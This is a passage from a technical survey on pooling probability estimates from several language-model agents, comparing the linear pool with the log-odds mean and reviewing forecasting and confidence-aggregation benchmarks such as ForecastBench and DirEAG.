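The main alternative to the linear pool is the log-odds mean, which is the geometric mean of the agents' odds, p/(1 − p), converted back to a probability. In the opening example, the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 19, and their geometric mean is 4.05. Converting back gives 4.05/5.05, or about 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the linear pool.

When the agents' probabilities are all on the same side of 0.5 but not all equal, the log-odds mean is further from 0.5 than the linear pool. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore describes the log-odds mean as a form of extremizing, but that description isn't always accurate.

 

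The linear pool of the probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 is 0.54 and their log-odds mean is 0.35, so the claim is more likely true under the first rule and more likely false under the second.

The rules differ mainly when an answer is near 0 or 1. In the next table, two agents answer 0.6 and 0.7 in every row, and only the third agent's answer varies.

| Third answer | Linear pool | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|
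| 0.0001 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.9999 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

One of n agents can move the linear pool by at most 1/n, but it can move the log-odds mean almost all the way to 0 or 1. If an agent raises its answer from 0.99 to 0.9999, the linear pool hardly changes, but the log-odds mean rises by nine percentage points. Yet Dai and Wang found that a language model's most extreme answers can be much less reliable than they look.

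The limits that handle answers of exactly 0 and 1 also reduce this problem. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) keeps every submitted probability between 0.02 and 0.98. With that limit, the log-odds mean in the bottom row would be 0.85 instead of 0.97.

Sometimes an answer near zero deserves this much influence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it a probability of 0.04%, with 49.98% for each of the others. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The linear pool gives the third bed 49.98%. The logarithmic pool, which extends the log-odds mean to more than two options, gives it 94.6%, which is far more sensible.

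That result depends on asking for all three probabilities. If the only claim were "the monster is under the third bed", both experts would answer 0.4998, and any average of their answers would also be 0.4998. Their answers would leave out the evidence that rules out the other beds, so the average could not reflect it.

The log-odds mean also does better in the coin example, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.139 for the linear pool. When only one agent sees tails and answers 0, the log-odds mean is 0, which is correct, while the linear pool is 0.33. When both agents see heads, both rules give 0.67 instead of the correct 0.80. However, the log-odds mean is too low on average. Half the coins are two-headed, and both agents and the linear pool average 0.5 over the 80 draws, but the log-odds mean averages 0.42.

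### What each rule guarantees

The Brier guarantee doesn't extend to the log-odds mean. Suppose two agents assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 to a false claim. Their average squared error is 0.615. The linear pool is 0.745, with a squared error of 0.555. The log-odds mean is 0.909, and its squared error of 0.826 is worse than the agents' average because the overconfident agent dominates the mean.

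The log-odds mean has a matching guarantee for the log score, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better, and an answer that is certain and wrong scores infinity. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that each measure has its own averaging rule, for which the group's score equals the members' average score minus a disagreement term that doesn't depend on the outcome. The rule for squared error is the arithmetic mean. For the log score it is the normalized geometric mean, which is the same as the log-odds mean when the claim is true-or-false.

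In the opening example, the agents' log scores are 0.511, 0.357 and 0.051, which average 0.306. The log-odds mean scores 0.221 and the linear pool scores 0.288, so both beat the average agent. The linear pool never does worse than the average agent on the log score, because the log score curves upward. It therefore has this guarantee under both measures, while the log-odds mean has it only under the log score.

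With a linear pool, the result also depends on whether agents update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two agents are at 0.5 and 0.9, and then everyone learns a fact that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which multiplies all odds by four. Updating each agent first gives 0.80 and 0.973, which average to 0.886. Pooling first gives 0.70, which the new fact raises to 0.903. The log-odds mean is 0.923 in either order, because the fact adds the same amount to every agent's log-odds. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) lists the property as an advantage of the logarithmic pool, and sensitivity to probabilities near zero as a drawback.

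The linear pool also gives an outcome the same probability however the other outcomes are divided up. Neyman describes two forecasters, one who gives sunny, cloudy and rainy weather probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another who gives 75%, 5% and 20%. The linear pool for sun is 67.5% whether cloudy and rainy are separate outcomes or combined into "not sunny". The logarithmic pool for sun is 75% when they are separate and 68% when they are combined. Anyone who uses the logarithmic pool therefore has to fix the list of options before asking, because merging options afterwards changes the answer.

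### Shared and separate evidence

Suppose both agents in the coin example see heads and answer 2/3. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, because the second answer adds no information, and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The agents' answers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the answers can be right in both. Satopää and colleagues point out that choosing a rule means assuming something about how the agents' evidence overlaps.

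Each separate piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Before any flip, the odds that the coin is two-headed are 1:1. One heads doubles them to 2:1, a probability of 2/3, and a second doubles them to 4:1, a probability of 4/5. Multiplying the ratios is correct if the two flips are conditionally independent, meaning independent once we know which coin was drawn.

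For n agents with conditionally independent evidence and the same prior probability p₀, the right answer is

log-odds of the answer = Σ log-odds of pᵢ − (n − 1) × log-odds of p₀

The formula adds the agents' log-odds instead of averaging them, then removes the extra copies of the prior. Each agent's answer already includes the prior, so a plain sum would count it n times. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, use the same reasoning to explain why an average tends to stay too close to the prior. Every forecast gives the prior some weight, but the combined answer should count that weight only once.

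The combined probability should move from the average away from the prior, which isn't always away from 0.5. Suppose only 10% of claims of some kind are true, and two agents with separate evidence both put one of them at 20%. Each agent's evidence raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Applying that factor twice gives odds of 9:16, or 36%. Pushing the 20% average toward 0 would move it in the wrong direction.

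In practice, agents' evidence usually overlaps in part. If two agents start from a probability of 1/2 and both answer 0.9, each has odds of 9:1. If all their evidence was shared, the right answer is 0.90. If a shared piece of evidence tripled the odds and each agent also had a private piece that tripled them, the combined odds are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:1, or a probability of 0.96. If all the evidence was private, the combined odds are 81:1, or 0.99.

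Overlap in the agents' evidence can even make the right probability less extreme than every agent's answer. Suppose shared evidence brings the odds to 9:1, one agent has private evidence that halves them, and the other has private evidence that divides them by three. The agents answer 0.82 and 0.75, but combining all the evidence gives odds of 1.5:1, or 0.60. Each answer reflects only one of the two private pieces, so the average understates the evidence against the statement. Lichtendahl and colleagues likewise found that shared information reduces the need to make an average more extreme, and can require making it less extreme.

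Conditional independence is also easy to assume by mistake. In another of Neyman's examples, a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the claim is that tomorrow's flip will be heads. Two agents each see a different practice flip come up heads, and both answer 2/3. The right combined answer is 3/4, but assuming conditional independence gives 4/5. The practice flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given only tomorrow's result, because each also carries information about the bias.

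Sometimes the agents' answers reveal nothing about what their combined evidence shows. Suppose a fair coin lies under each of two cups, and the claim is that the coins show the same side. An agent that looks under only one cup has to answer 0.5, whatever it sees. Two agents that look under different cups therefore both answer 0.5, although together they have seen enough to know whether the claim is true. They can find out only by combining the evidence itself, which Gneiting and Ranjan call the theoretically optimal strategy.

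### The case for each rule

The linear pool is exactly right when the agents are rival models and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which one. Each model's weight is then the chance that it is correct. If one model gives a claim 0.9, another gives it 0.3, and each is equally likely to be correct, the probability of the claim is 0.6. Averages of neural networks rest on similar reasoning. Rahaman and Thiery describe them as crude but practical approximations of an average over all the models that fit the data, weighted by their plausibility.

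Calibrated agents with independent evidence should add their log-odds, not average them, as the coin example shows. This contradicts a view cited in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, which asks language models for the probability that a statement is true. On that view, the log-odds mean is the ideal rule for calibrated agents with conditionally independent judgments. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives conditions under which the log-odds mean is exact for two agents: the prior odds are even, the agents' evidence is conditionally independent, and both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. For example, if each agent's evidence justifies odds of 4:1 and both report 16:1, the log-odds mean is 16:1, which is what the combined evidence supports. Averaging halves the sum of the reported log-odds, which cancels the exaggeration. With five agents, each would have to report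 log-odds five times as large as its evidence justifies.

Both rules can also be justified as ways to reduce noise rather than combine evidence. Suppose all the agents would give the same probability if they reasoned perfectly, but each answer misses it by a random amount. If the errors average to zero on the probability scale, the linear pool is the natural estimate. If they average to zero on the log-odds scale, the log-odds mean is. Satopää and colleagues reject this picture for human forecasters because it implies that everyone applies the same procedure to the same data and makes many small mistakes, but it fairly describes repeated calls to one language model with the same prompt. Averaging these calls is a reasonable way to reduce the noise, but there is little reason to add up their log-odds as if each call had brought new evidence.

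Different models are somewhere in between. They learn from overlapping text, and Lichtendahl and colleagues note that models often pick up similar features from their training data. Agents that search separately or receive different documents have more private evidence, so their average is more likely to be too cautious.

The choice between the linear pool and the log-odds mean hardly matters when the agents' answers are close together. For probabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the linear pool is 0.85 and the log-odds mean is 0.855. The choice matters more when the agents disagree widely or one of them is nearly certain. According to Neyman, the logarithmic pool has typically done better than the linear pool on real-world forecasts, but results with language models are mixed. Peng and colleagues had better results with linear pooling, and Murphy with log-odds. The linear pool is safer if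 the agents often answer 0 or 100 without good reason, while the log-odds mean is more useful if their extreme answers have proved reliable on labelled questions.

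## What averaging probabilities has gained in forecasting tests

A forecast is a truth probability for a claim about the future, such as "the central bank will cut interest rates before June". Forecasting is a good test of averaged probabilities because nobody knows the outcome when the agents answer, and events later settle it. As shown in the previous section, the plain mean of differing forecasts always has a Brier score lower than the average of the individual scores. The tests measure how much lower, and how the mean compares with the best member and with a constant forecast of 0.5, which always scores 0.25.

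### An early test with twelve models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament that ran on the forecasting website Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. Topics included interest rates, literary prizes and conflict in the Middle East. The researchers put each question to the models within two days of its opening, before anyone knew the outcome. Each model answered each question three times, and the models' combined forecast was the median of all the answers, not the mean.

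The group of twelve models had a Brier score of 0.20. The median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants scored 0.19, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 31 questions, a follow-up test could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08. Even GPT-4, which scored 0.15 alone, led the group by less than that. The twelve models' scores average 0.23, so the group did better than a typical member but worse than its best one.

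The models also leaned toward "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, but 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The models' actual bias may be smaller than this 12-point gap, because chance typically moves the share of "yes" outcomes by about 9 points in a set of 31 questions.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did slightly better than the model's own revision, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

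### Ten runs of one system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten agents on each question. Each agent chooses its own news searches, so the ten can read different articles and arrive at different probabilities. The table shows how several ways of combining these probabilities performed on 498 forecasting questions from ForecastBench, a public collection.

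| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One of the ten forecasts, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean, without the lowest and highest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A language model picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor agent investigates disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean, then moved away from 0.5 | 0.1076 |

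Taking the mean lowered the score by 0.0042, or 3.6%. Because this reduction equals the average variance of the forecasts, the ten runs typically differed from their mean by only 6 or 7 percentage points. (The random choice adds some noise. In a second comparison, the single forecast scored 0.1199.)

The mean, trimmed mean and median are practically tied, because repeated runs of one well-built system seldom produce the wild answers that a median guards against. The choice mattered more with human forecasters. In ForecastBench's survey of the general public, with an average of 49 answers to each question, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. For superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, the scores were 0.1110 and 0.1123.

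Alur and colleagues also collected 50 runs for each of 1,610 harder questions, covering 322 prediction markets at five dates each. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. When the researchers drew groups of different sizes from the 50 runs, the score fell sharply between one and five runs and only a little more by fifteen. Estimates of quantities follow the same pattern.

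### Can a language model do better than the mean?

Asking a language model to pick the best of the ten forecasts, or to weigh them and write its own, gave a worse score than the mean. According to Alur and colleagues, models that combine forecasts this way give outliers too much weight. The supervisor agent in their system works differently:

1. It reads the reasoning behind all ten forecasts and lists the points on which they disagree.
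2. It runs new searches to settle those points, for example to find out how often similar events have happened.
3. It proposes a new forecast and rates its own confidence in the change.
4. The new forecast replaces the mean only if that confidence is high.

This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125. The advantage may not carry over to other systems. When Murphy tried a similar method on ForecastBench, giving the combining model the agents' reasoning but not their probabilities, it did worse than the plain mean.

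The last row of the table shows a larger improvement from a simpler step. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of the mean by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81. They took the multiplier from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to these questions. The gain of 0.0064 exceeds the gain from averaging itself, which suggests that the mean was underconfident. But such corrections don't help every system. Murphy found no clear overall gain for forecasts by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

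### Plain mean or log-odds mean over five trials

Murphy compared the plain mean with the log-odds mean on 400 ForecastBench questions, running a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent up to five times on each. Half of the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half asked whether a figure such as a share price would rise above its current value. Accuracy improved with more trials, and the log-odds mean did slightly better than the plain mean. The agent keeps its probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98, which limits how far a single extreme answer can move the log-odds mean.

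Murphy also tested a version that moves the log-odds mean closer to 0.5 when the trials disagree. The best setting, chosen on other questions, was no adjustment.

In one of Murphy's examples, averaging gave only a fifth of the weight to the forecast that used the decisive fact. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five trials with different searches gave an average probability of 0.57. The lone forecast of 0.28 came from a trial that accounted for the site's use of fixed map images, which people have to edit by hand. The name did not appear in time. The mean's squared error was 0.32, slightly better than the average trial's (about 0.36) but far worse than that of the trial with the decisive fact (0.08).

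Averaging gains less when an agent's forecasts vary less between trials. When Murphy had the agent keep a running summary of its evidence and current probability, the typical spread between trials on market questions fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. By the ambiguity decomposition, the maximum gain from averaging fell from roughly 0.009 to 0.001. The averaged forecasts still improved because the individual trials had become more accurate.

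### When the answer has already leaked

Many tests use questions whose outcomes are already public, because waiting for events takes time. A model's training data may include those outcomes. This problem, called contamination, can let a single model or an average score well through recall rather than forecasting skill.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) measured the effect of averaging on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Ten large commercial models and five small ones that run on a local computer estimated probabilities without web search. The first set had 208 questions, of which 160 had an outcome before September 2025. Some models had training data from as late as August 2025, so they may have seen some of those outcomes. To avoid this, a second set used 94 questions with later outcomes, including the other 48 from the first set.

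| Forecast | Brier score, all 208 questions | Brier score, 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Mean of five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Mean of all fifteen | 0.266 | 0.313 |

The small models' score was 35.8% worse than the commercial models' on the first set but only 8.9% worse on the clean set. The commercial models' lead therefore came largely from knowing outcomes. The gap was also much smaller, at 13.4%, on the 48 questions in both sets, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the narrower gap.

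Individually, every model with training data recent enough to cover some outcomes was right more often on those questions, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On the clean questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Choosing group members by their scores on the first set would therefore have favored models that remembered outcomes from their training data.

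Web search can also leak answers into forecasting tests. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, recorded what four commercial search services returned while prediction-market questions were still open. They later repeated the searches with a filter meant to exclude newer pages. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results came close to stating the outcome. Newer information can get past the filter because a page can keep its old date after its content changes, for example when a website replaces a match preview with a report of the result.

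Other researchers report much lower rates, but they count individual search results instead of questions. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their results revealed later information, and Murphy found 1.5% after filtering. At a rate of 1.5%, an agent that reads 100 results has a 78% chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks occur independently.

A single leak doesn't always reveal the answer, though. Alur and colleagues set their forecast to 0.5 on every question that had at least five suspicious results, and the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They also tested the system on markets that were still open, where leaks are impossible. On the 64 that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market price.

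### Weights learned from past forecasts

On the 94 clean questions, the mean of the fifteen models' forecasts scored 0.313, considerably worse than answering 0.5 every time. Its AUROC was 0.498, so it was no better than chance at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The median scored even worse, at 0.343. Without search, the models had little information about these events but still gave confident answers.

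*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* then used the 160 older questions to train two methods of combining the models. A logistic regression, which multiplies each model's probability by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability, scored 0.241 on the clean questions. A small neural network, which can learn more complicated combinations, scored 0.264. Both did better than every individual model.

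A constant forecast of 0.5 would achieve seven eighths of the improvement from 0.313 to 0.241. The regression did extract some information, as its AUROC of 0.633 shows. Yet it was closer to the truth than the mean was on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a minority of questions on which the mean was badly wrong.

The study's explanation is that learned weights exploit differences between the models' errors. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were, but only −0.08 with its accuracy. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

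Reduced overconfidence explains the result at least as well. The study also included a search for a short formula that imitates the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. Its output always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so it is never badly overconfident. On the clean questions it scored 0.243, almost as well as the regression on all fifteen models.

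The older questions are also poor training data, because a model that has memorized their outcomes can get too much weight on new ones. The regression produced a gain on the clean questions despite this problem.

### Pairs of models on ForecastBench

Peng and colleagues tested learned weights on a much larger scale. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 forecasts in common, and identified the strongest model in each group. They then combined every pair of the remaining models, 1,121 pairs in all. The learned linear rule is

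combined forecast = min(1, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

The weights can't be negative, but unlike the weights in a linear pool, they don't have to add up to 1. The learned log-odds rule does the same with log-odds. The table shows how often each rule at least matched both members of the pair, and how often it at least matched the group's strongest model.

| Rule | Both members, Brier score | Both members, ECE | Strongest model, Brier score |
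|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 65.7% | 42.0% | 6.2% |
| Log-odds mean | 61.5% | 41.9% | 4.6% |
| Learned linear weights | 95.7% | 62.9% | 28.1% |
| Learned log-odds weights | 91.2% | 51.5% | 7.5% |

In about a third of the model pairs, the better model alone beat the plain mean. The plain mean did less well on calibration, with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than at least one of the two models in 58% of pairs.

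Part of the benefit of learned weights comes from rescaling the forecasts rather than combining them. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.59 and Llama 3 70B with 0.07. If both answer 0.9, the combined forecast is 0.60, and it can never exceed 0.67. This pair scored 0.141, compared with 0.168 for the group's strongest model, but the combined forecast is mostly one model's forecast reduced by a third. This reduction helps when models lean toward "yes", as they did in the test by Schoenegger and colleagues.

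This probably also explains why learned linear weights did so much better than learned log-odds weights. Multiplying a probability by a number below 1 always lowers it, which can correct a lean toward "yes". Multiplying log-odds by such a number moves the probability toward 0.5, so it raises forecasts below 0.5 and makes the lean worse.

Newer models seem to need less rescaling. In the nine groups without the most recent models, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.80. In the seven groups that included them, the weights summed to between 0.99 and 1.06. In the largest group, for example, the best pair was Claude Opus 4.1 with a weight of 0.44 and GPT-5 Mini with 0.59, which is close to a plain mean. The groups also answered different questions, so the models may not fully explain the difference.

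Peng and colleagues tested whether adjusting single models would work as well as combining two. They adjusted each weaker model's probabilities separately, using a function fitted on the training questions. The best adjusted model matched the best pair in only two of the 16 groups. This suggests that combining helps, but the comparison favours pairs because a group has, on average, about 70 pairs and only 12 weaker models, so the best pair's score benefits more from luck. The adjustment also differed from multiplying a probability by a constant.

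The same kind of selection affects the study's main result, that at least one pair with learned linear weights matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. The researchers identified both the strongest model and the best pair by their scores on the test questions, and someone choosing in advance would not have those scores. The percentages in the table are less affected because they count all the pairs. The training and test questions were also split randomly, so both came from the same period, and the weights could do worse on later questions.

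### Why the results differ

How much a group gains depends on how similar its members' errors are. The formula has the same form as the one for mixtures of models that estimate quantities:

Brier score of the mean = S × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Here S is the average Brier score of the n members, and r is the average product of two different members' errors, divided by S. As n grows, the averaged forecast's Brier score approaches S × r. The table shows the formula applied to two of the tests.

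| Test | Average member | Mean | r | Limit for unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one system, with search (Alur and colleagues) | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.96 | 0.114 |
| Fifteen models, without search (*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 208 questions) | 0.342 | 0.266 | 0.76 | 0.261 |

The fifteen models disagreed widely, and averaging their forecasts cut their error score by 22%. The mean beat the best single model, which scored 0.273. But the individual models were so inaccurate that the mean still did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, and adding any number of similar models would not have changed that. The ten runs gained only 3.6% from averaging but were far more accurate throughout. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to whether the average is accurate.

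In forecasting, part of r comes from chance in the events themselves rather than from the agents. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and every agent answers 0.7, they all make the same error whether or not it happens, with an expected square of 0.21. No averaging rule can remove this part, which is larger for events that are hard to predict.

The choice of questions therefore affects both the scores and the room for improvement. In Peng and colleagues' study, the strongest single models had Brier scores of 0.075 to 0.111 on politics and 0.210 to 0.247 on finance. The finance scores are close to what a constant forecast of 0.5 achieves, so weaker models were not far behind, and learned linear weights matched the strongest model more often on finance than on politics. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, which is another reason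 not to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions.

Access to search matters more than averaging. On the 64 markets that closed soon after the forecasts, the system that Alur and colleagues tested scored 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it (lower is better). Recent events had changed the odds, and without search none of the agents knew about them, so their forecasts shared an error that averaging could not remove.

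Averaging forecasts from agents that read the same search results can reduce misreadings but can't supply information missing from those results. Tao and colleagues had several models read identical stored search results for 144 questions with known outcomes, and all were less accurate than the market. On the forecasts furthest behind the market, public information missing from the search results explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did.

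Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Any two services returned largely different pages. Giving agents different search services may therefore add more variety than giving them different models, although a weak service would make some agents' forecasts worse.

### Choosing members for variety

The most accurate models do not always make the best group. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison and colleagues studied how to choose models under a fixed limit on the number of forecasts. According to Peng and colleagues' summary of the results, leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and a somewhat weaker model with different errors can add more than another strong one.

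Prediction markets are an example of a member with different information. On the 1,610 market questions, the forecasting system that Alur and colleagues built scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average that gave the system about one third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market price scored 0.097. The weighted average scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone.

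A few well-chosen models seem to be enough. With learned linear weights, Peng and colleagues found a combination of weaker models that matched the strongest model in 11 of 16 groups using two models, 12 using three, and 11 using four or five. Saving money this way is harder, because when the two models' combined price per word of input had to be lower than the strongest model's, a pair matched it in only two of the 16 groups and came within 5% of its score in five.

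## Averaging the confidence agents state in their own answers

Unlike forecasts of one event, confidence scores can refer to different answers, as in the example of Europe's longest river. Suppose five agents solve a maths problem. Three answer 42, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two answer 36, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The table shows five ways to combine these replies.

| Calculation | Score for 42 | Score for 36 | Assumption |
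|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the supporters' scores | 0.80 | 0.75 | The other agents' answers carry no information |
| Supporters' scores added up, divided by five | 0.48 | 0.30 | Dissenters give the answer no chance at all |
| Share of total confidence | 0.62 | 0.38 | One of the proposed answers is right |
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.40 | One of the proposed answers is right, and all replies are equally reliable |
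| Mean of all five scores | 0.78 | 0.78 | None that fits: it refers to neither answer |

The supporters' mean scores can't both be probabilities of being right, because they add up to 1.55 and at most one of the answers is right. The mean also ignores how many agents gave each answer, so an answer from one agent with a score of 0.95 beats an answer from four agents with scores of 0.9.

Counting dissenters as zero comes closest to a proper probability. The two dissenters can assign probabilities of at most 0.1 and 0.4 to 42, so its mean probability across all five agents is between 0.48 and (2.4 + 0.1 + 0.4)/5 = 0.58. The upper figure is exact if 42 and 36 are the only possible answers. On a question with four options, spreading each dissenter's remaining probability evenly over the other three gives 0.51. Each of these numbers is a linear pool of the agents' probabilities that 42 is correct,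 although it still reflects their overconfidence.

The two shares add up to 1, but they don't reflect how sure the agents are overall. If all five agents halved their scores, 42 would still have 0.62 of the total confidence. If all five gave the same answer with a score of 0.1, that answer's share would be 1. A share can be used as a probability only if a test on labelled questions shows that it is calibrated.

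The mean of all five scores instead estimates the fraction of the replies that are right. Here that fraction can't exceed 0.60, whichever answer is correct, so the mean of 0.78 is too high. A single question is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because calibrated agents with different evidence will sometimes disagree. Over many questions, however, the agents' average accuracy can't exceed the average vote share of the most common answer. If their average confidence exceeds that share, they are overconfident. This check doesn't require an answer key.

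### Asking every agent about every answer

Once the candidate answers are known, each agent can give the probability that each candidate is true. This supplies the dissenters' missing probabilities, and each average then refers to a single claim. With five agents and two candidates, this takes ten more calls. Each agent's scores may need to be divided by their total before averaging, as in DINCO, because they can add up to more than 1. Jhang notes that this can happen even when a model lists all its scores in one reply.

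In *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) averaged log-probabilities across models instead of stated confidence. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each wrote a response, and each model then scored all three responses by the average log-probability it assigned to their words. If the answers had no clear majority, the response with the highest mean score was selected. Scoring a finished text is much faster than writing a new one, because the model can process all the words at once.

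On ARC, a set of school science questions, this raised accuracy from 83.9% with random tie-breaking to 89.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy with three responses per model rose only from 76.2% to 77.2%, and nine responses from the best model alone reached 82.6%. The score measures how predictable a text is, so it can help choose an answer but isn't the probability that the answer is right.

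### How DirEAG weighs confidence and dissent

The simple formulas fix in advance how much dissent should lower a score. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, a paper from August 2026, learn this from labelled questions instead. They put each problem to one model five times, with prompts that range from cautious to highly confident, and collect an answer and a confidence score each time. The method, short for Dirichlet Evidence Aggregation, then works as follows:

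1. It corrects each score for its prompt. The log-odds of the corrected score q are b + s × the log-odds of the stated score. Each prompt has its own b, and all prompts share a positive slope s, so a higher stated score under the same prompt never becomes a lower corrected one.
2. It adds up the evidence for each distinct answer.
3. It adds up the evidence for an extra state, "none of these".
4. It divides each total by the sum of all the totals and picks the answer with the largest share.
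5. It corrects that share with a second log-odds formula, fitted on separate labelled questions.

The evidence totals in steps 2 and 3 are

evidence for an answer = c + Σ w·q, over the replies that gave this answer

evidence for "none of these" = c + β + γ × Σ w·(1 − q), over all replies

Each prompt has its own weight w. The constant c gives every state a small starting amount, and β adds a fixed amount to "none of these". γ sets how strongly doubt about the given answers counts as evidence that they are all wrong. The states' totals are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The shares in step 4 are the mean of this distribution.

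Two of the earlier calculations are special cases in which the scores stay uncorrected, every prompt has a weight of 1, and c and β are zero. If γ is 1, the evidence in the example is 2.4 for 42, 1.5 for 36 and 1.1 for "none of these", so 42 gets 2.4/5 = 0.48, the same as when dissenters count as zero. If γ is 0, "none of these" gets nothing and 42 gets 0.62, its share of total confidence. If γ is between 0 and 1, 42 gets between 0.48 and 0.62.

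Xu and colleagues fit the first 14 numbers together by maximizing the probability that the method gives to the correct answer, or to "none of these" if no reply contains the correct answer. The final correction adds two more numbers.

### DirEAG's results

The tests covered three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of problems: GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) and GSM-Hard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on two of the sets. "Agreement" is the share of five replies to a neutral prompt that gave the most common answer.

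| Problems | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Single score | 75.8% | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.708 |
| GSM8K | Mean confidence | 89.9% | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.846 |
| GSM8K | Agreement | 92.7% | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.854 |
| GSM8K | DirEAG | 89.1% | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.862 |
| GSM-Hard | Single score | 35.2% | 0.595 | 0.579 | 0.666 |
| GSM-Hard | Mean confidence | 45.6% | 0.133 | 0.196 | 0.806 |
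| GSM-Hard | Agreement | 55.9% | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.811 |
| GSM-Hard | DirEAG | 44.6% | 0.056 | 0.160 | 0.844 |

On GSM8K, agreement had the best calibration. On GSM-Hard, DirEAG had the lowest calibration error, followed by mean confidence, and agreement was worse than both. Agreement still found the right answer most often. Some of that lead may come from the prompts, because mean confidence and DirEAG used the five steered prompts. Each method also picks its own answers, so the scores being compared aren't all for the same answers.

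DirEAG had the lowest ECE of all the methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set. It did less well at ranking. SteerConf, the earlier method that supplied the five prompts, combines the scores with its own fixed rule, which had a higher AUROC than DirEAG in eight of the nine combinations.

In another baseline, the model was asked to give five candidate answers with probabilities in a single reply. According to Jhang's summary, Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that this method reduces calibration error. In this comparison, it had a lower ECE than asking for a single score in four combinations and a higher one in five. It performed worst with Mistral-7B, whose top-rated candidate sometimes differed from the answer it reached in its written working.

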